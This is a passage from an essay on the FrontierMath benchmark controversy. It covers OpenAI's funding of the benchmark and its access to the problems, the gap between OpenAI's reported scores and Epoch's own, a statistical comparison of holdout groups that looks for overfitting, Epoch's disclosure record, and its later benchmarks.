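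Rute thought Buzzard was right to feel tricked, because about a quarter of the problems were far easier than the publicity suggested. Glazer had written in December that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, and that of the problems models had solved, about 40% were from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and 10% from Tier 3. If these proportions held for o3, a score of 25% would mean that it solved about 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3. This would still have been a large advance on earlier models, but o3 would have failed on about 90% of the research-level problems, which were the ones Buzzard had been talking about.

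Buzzard also raised an objection that better disclosure could not have resolved. He did not accept that finding a number is the same as doing mathematics, and he wanted AI systems to produce formal proofs that a program such as Lean can check.

One commenter beneath meemi's post proposed that Epoch publicly commit to three things:

- full transparency about any funding from for-profit organisations, or from nonprofits affiliated with them
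- no access to its benchmarks for any company
- no non-disclosure agreements about such arrangements

The commenter wanted Epoch to make these commitments legally binding if possible, and to try to get out of any existing contract that conflicted with them. They also suggested that people regularly ask Epoch whether it had undisclosed funders, and that it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". That way, an organisation barred from naming its sponsor could still let people know there was something it could not discuss.

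Epoch accepted much of the first proposal when it promised to disclose industry sponsorship, but it did not adopt the other two. A ban on company access would have prevented hill climbing and made the promise about training unnecessary, but it would also have taken away much of what OpenAI was paying for. Expense was another argument for letting companies run the test themselves. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* estimated that OpenAI had spent about $400,000 running o3 on ARC-AGI, enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch.

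Myers preferred the approach of the AIMO competition, which the trading firm XTX funds. The organisers run the models themselves, without internet access, on problems they use only once and do not give to the developers. Under these rules, a sponsor's promises matter much less. But the organisers need new problems for every round, and developers have to hand over a model that can run offline, which OpenAI did not do with its best models.

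## What Epoch disclosed and tested afterwards, 2025–2026

In early 2025 Epoch began testing OpenAI's reasoning models itself and got much lower scores than OpenAI had. OpenAI had reported 32% on FrontierMath for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, but Epoch got 11%. OpenAI released o3 that April. Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025) that Epoch scored it at about 10%, below both o3-mini's score and the 25% OpenAI had announced for o3 the previous December.

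In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalled asking Epoch's Glazer about the December score the day after it was announced. The author was shocked by it, and so was Glazer, who expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once o3-mini was available to try, the author concluded that they had read too much into the score.

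### Why the scores differed

Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could only guess at the reasons for the gap. In the notes to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits during a test) or let the model use more computing power on each problem. The problem sets also differed. OpenAI probably used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 version. Crouse added that the December o3 was a prerelease version.

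The change of problems cannot explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set kept those 180 problems, o3 would still have scored about 16% even if it had failed every problem that Epoch added. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 20%, well above the 11% that Epoch measured.

Computing power is a more likely explanation, at least for o3. In October 2025 Epoch ran GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, on the 290 problems 32 times (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run, but 46% at least once across all the runs. A system that makes many attempts and is good at recognising the right one could therefore score far above a single run. If the 7% on OpenAI's December chart was the score for one attempt, Epoch's 10% is no worse than OpenAI's comparable figure.

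The gap does not show that OpenAI's models had overfitted, meaning that they did better on problems OpenAI had seen than on comparable unseen ones. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so overfitting would tend to raise both scores, unless only the prerelease o3 had overfitted.

But Epoch's low score does not rule out an effect from OpenAI's access either, because a model could score 10% and still have got some of those answers right because of that access. To look for overfitting, Epoch needed to compare one model's scores, under the same settings, on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions it did not have.

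### The finished holdout sets

OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, the harder set that OpenAI commissioned next, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Withholding the statements addresses Romer's objection that OpenAI could pay mathematicians for the missing solutions, because OpenAI has no copy of those 20 problems to give them.

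Because OpenAI has the problem statements in Tiers 1–3, it can run its models on them itself. It ran ChatGPT Agent on the problems 16 times, and Epoch graded the answers. For Tier 4, Epoch has to run the whole test, which means sending the withheld statements to OpenAI's computers. For some of the tests below, Epoch entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website. When it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in a similar way, it used a setting that stopped Google from storing the conversations or training on them. Epoch did not mention an equivalent setting when it reported the ChatGPT runs.

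Epoch has published the following results for OpenAI's models on the two groups of problems.

| Model and test | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions Epoch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, October 2025 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4, January 2026 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4, March 2026 | 25% | 55% |
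| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3, March 2026 | 52% | 42% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the second from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, where Epoch reported "no evidence of over-fitting". Epoch also reported that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did ten points better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, which is what a sceptic would expect to see. Whether this means anything depends on how much scores vary by luck. (The calculations that follow are the writer's own, not Epoch's.) Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each problem. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the two groups, which is roughly the size of gap that luck alone typically produces, is

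√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the smaller group. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it is larger than about two standard errors, which here is 15 points. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap is only 1.3 standard errors, and luck would produce one at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

The same arithmetic limits how reassuring the result is, because it is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of more than 20 points. If OpenAI's access gave it a 15-point advantage, a test of this size would detect that only about half the time.

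On Tier 4, by contrast, all three models did better on the problems that Epoch had withheld, whereas an overfitted model should do worse on them. Epoch tested closely related models on the same 48 problems, so the three results are not independent. But none of them suggests that OpenAI's access raised its scores.

These results may suggest that the withheld problems are easier. If the two groups were equally hard and the model had no advantage on either, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Epoch said it would choose the withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3 at random, but it does not seem to have published how it chose the 20 problems in Tier 4. If those 20 are easier, they could hide a real advantage on the other 28.

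Scores from other developers' models would help to settle this, because those companies have only the twelve problems that Epoch has made public. If a Google model matched GPT-5.4 Pro, with 25% on the 28 problems OpenAI has and 55% on the 20 withheld from it, the withheld problems would be easier and OpenAI's access would have made no visible difference. If the Google model also scored 55% on the withheld problems but only 10% on the other 28, OpenAI's models would look suspiciously good on the problems OpenAI has.

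Epoch has already done the necessary tests by running Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy on the same 48 problems, but their scores by group do not seem to be public. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the problems and would be more informative than another test of an OpenAI model.

The total scores show at least that a company can do well without the access OpenAI has. Gemini 3 Pro held the Tier 4 record, at 19%, until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

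No holdout set can rule out meemi's main worry, that OpenAI would use FrontierMath to guide development. If OpenAI used the benchmark scores to pick better training methods, its models would improve on the withheld problems too, and their scores there would be similar to their scores on the problems OpenAI had.

### Whether Epoch kept its promises

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell the public and future contributors about industry sponsorship and data access from the outset. It has mostly kept its promise to the public. Its results pages, including Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark", and link to Epoch's conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch also included the exact numbers in its announcement of GPT-5.4's score. Our World in Data passed the information on when it reused the scores in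 *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

Epoch's disclosures have not been entirely consistent. In its October 2025 newsletter about GPT-5's repeated runs, Epoch thanked OpenAI for free use of its models but did not mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark or had the solutions. On an overview page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch wrote only that OpenAI supports the project, which is about as vague as the acknowledgement of December 2024. These lapses are fairly minor, because readers of either page could find the details elsewhere on Epoch's website.

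Epoch has also disclosed work for OpenAI's competitors. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* states near the top that Google commissioned the study of its model and that OpenAI has access to FrontierMath. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch noted that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement with xAI and would publish the results whatever they were. Under its 2024 contract with OpenAI, Epoch had needed the company's permission to name it.

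#### What the Tier 4 contributors could read

Epoch collected many of the Tier 4 problems through a two-day symposium in 2025, for which several dozen mathematicians each prepared a problem based on their own research. On the event's website, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its financial support and said OpenAI could use the problems "for evaluations", except some that Epoch was holding back. Anyone who read this before taking part knew that OpenAI was paying and roughly what it would get, an improvement on 2024, when many contributors knew neither.

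The notice did not mention who would own the problems. The phrase "for evaluations" could include hill climbing, so a mathematician who objected to that could not tell from the wording whether OpenAI was free to do it.

Epoch had approached other mathematicians before it planned the symposium. According to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025), its first requests offered money for a particular type of problem, and many recipients ignored them because they had not heard of the sender or did not want the money. No copy of these requests is public, so outsiders cannot check whether Epoch named OpenAI in them. Contributors again had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Scientific American reported that these agreements required them to communicate only through the messaging app Signal.

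#### Open Problems

Epoch chose different terms for its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no solutions for a sponsor to see. Epoch instead sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed answer works.

Epoch released a pilot version with 14 problems in early 2026. It named the funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, in the first line of the announcement. It also committed to granting access to the verifiers "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who proposed the problem, and all three share the right to publish the solution.

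According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer when the full version launched in July 2026, but Epoch developed the benchmark independently and is its sole owner. OpenAI therefore still had access that its competitors lacked, although this time they could buy it too.

A company could use a verifier to train a model by having it propose many answers and rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts one. The model would rarely succeed on unsolved problems, so it might not learn much this way. Still, Epoch's published terms do not cover this use. They also don't give the price, so it is unclear whether a university or a small company could afford access.

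#### FrontierMath Erdős

In September 2026 Epoch released a benchmark of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a computer can check the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch has published the problems and the code for running the test. OpenAI has no special access, and anyone can repeat the test on any model they can use.

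Since the problems are public, solutions will eventually appear in training data. Epoch plans to track when each problem was solved, so that it can drop any solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. This may soon leave a much smaller benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI.

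Epoch did not name a funder in the paper, on the results page or in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. GPT-6 Astra's official run cost roughly $20,000 in computing, and all of its attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch did not say who paid for the computing.

Epoch may have paid from its general funds, in which case it had no sponsorship to disclose. But OpenAI had let Epoch use its models for free in an earlier experiment, so readers might reasonably wonder whether it did so again. Epoch could have answered that question in one sentence. The omission matters more here than it would for a small test, because GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the five models to solve anything in the official runs, and Epoch then gave it many extra attempts.

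### Errors in the problems, and the end of Tier 4

The holdout results are also weakened by a problem unrelated to OpenAI's access, which is that a large share of the problems contained errors. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and assumed 10% to be cautious. It found and fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026 while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. In May, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark.

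On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), all the models' scores rose, but their rankings stayed broadly the same.

All results in the table above come from the old version. The errors affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch does not seem to have published how many of those were in the holdout set. If more of the flawed problems were among the 28 that OpenAI has, that could partly explain why its models did worse on those 28. In Tiers 1–3, the errors could have hidden an advantage or created a false one.

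Epoch could use the faulty answers in its key to look for signs that OpenAI's models were trained on OpenAI's copy of the solutions. A model trained on them might repeat the key's mistakes, while a model that works out a problem properly should usually reach the true answer. Epoch keeps models' old answers and has regraded some of them, so it could check whether OpenAI's models reproduced the mistakes more often than other companies' models did. It does not appear to have published such a check, or a new comparison of the two groups using the corrected problems.

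That comparison can no longer be made with the newest models on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it is so easy that it can't distinguish between the best models. When a model misses only one problem, its results can't show a meaningful gap between two groups.

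The score is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra's ability is real. Epoch had withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. Even if all seven problems it removed were among those 20, 13 would remain, and GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of them. The main doubt is that Epoch had by then sent the withheld problem statements to OpenAI's computers in several rounds of testing, so their secrecy depended partly on OpenAI not keeping or using them. Anthropic never had OpenAI's access to the problems, and its Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 remaining problems (87.8%).
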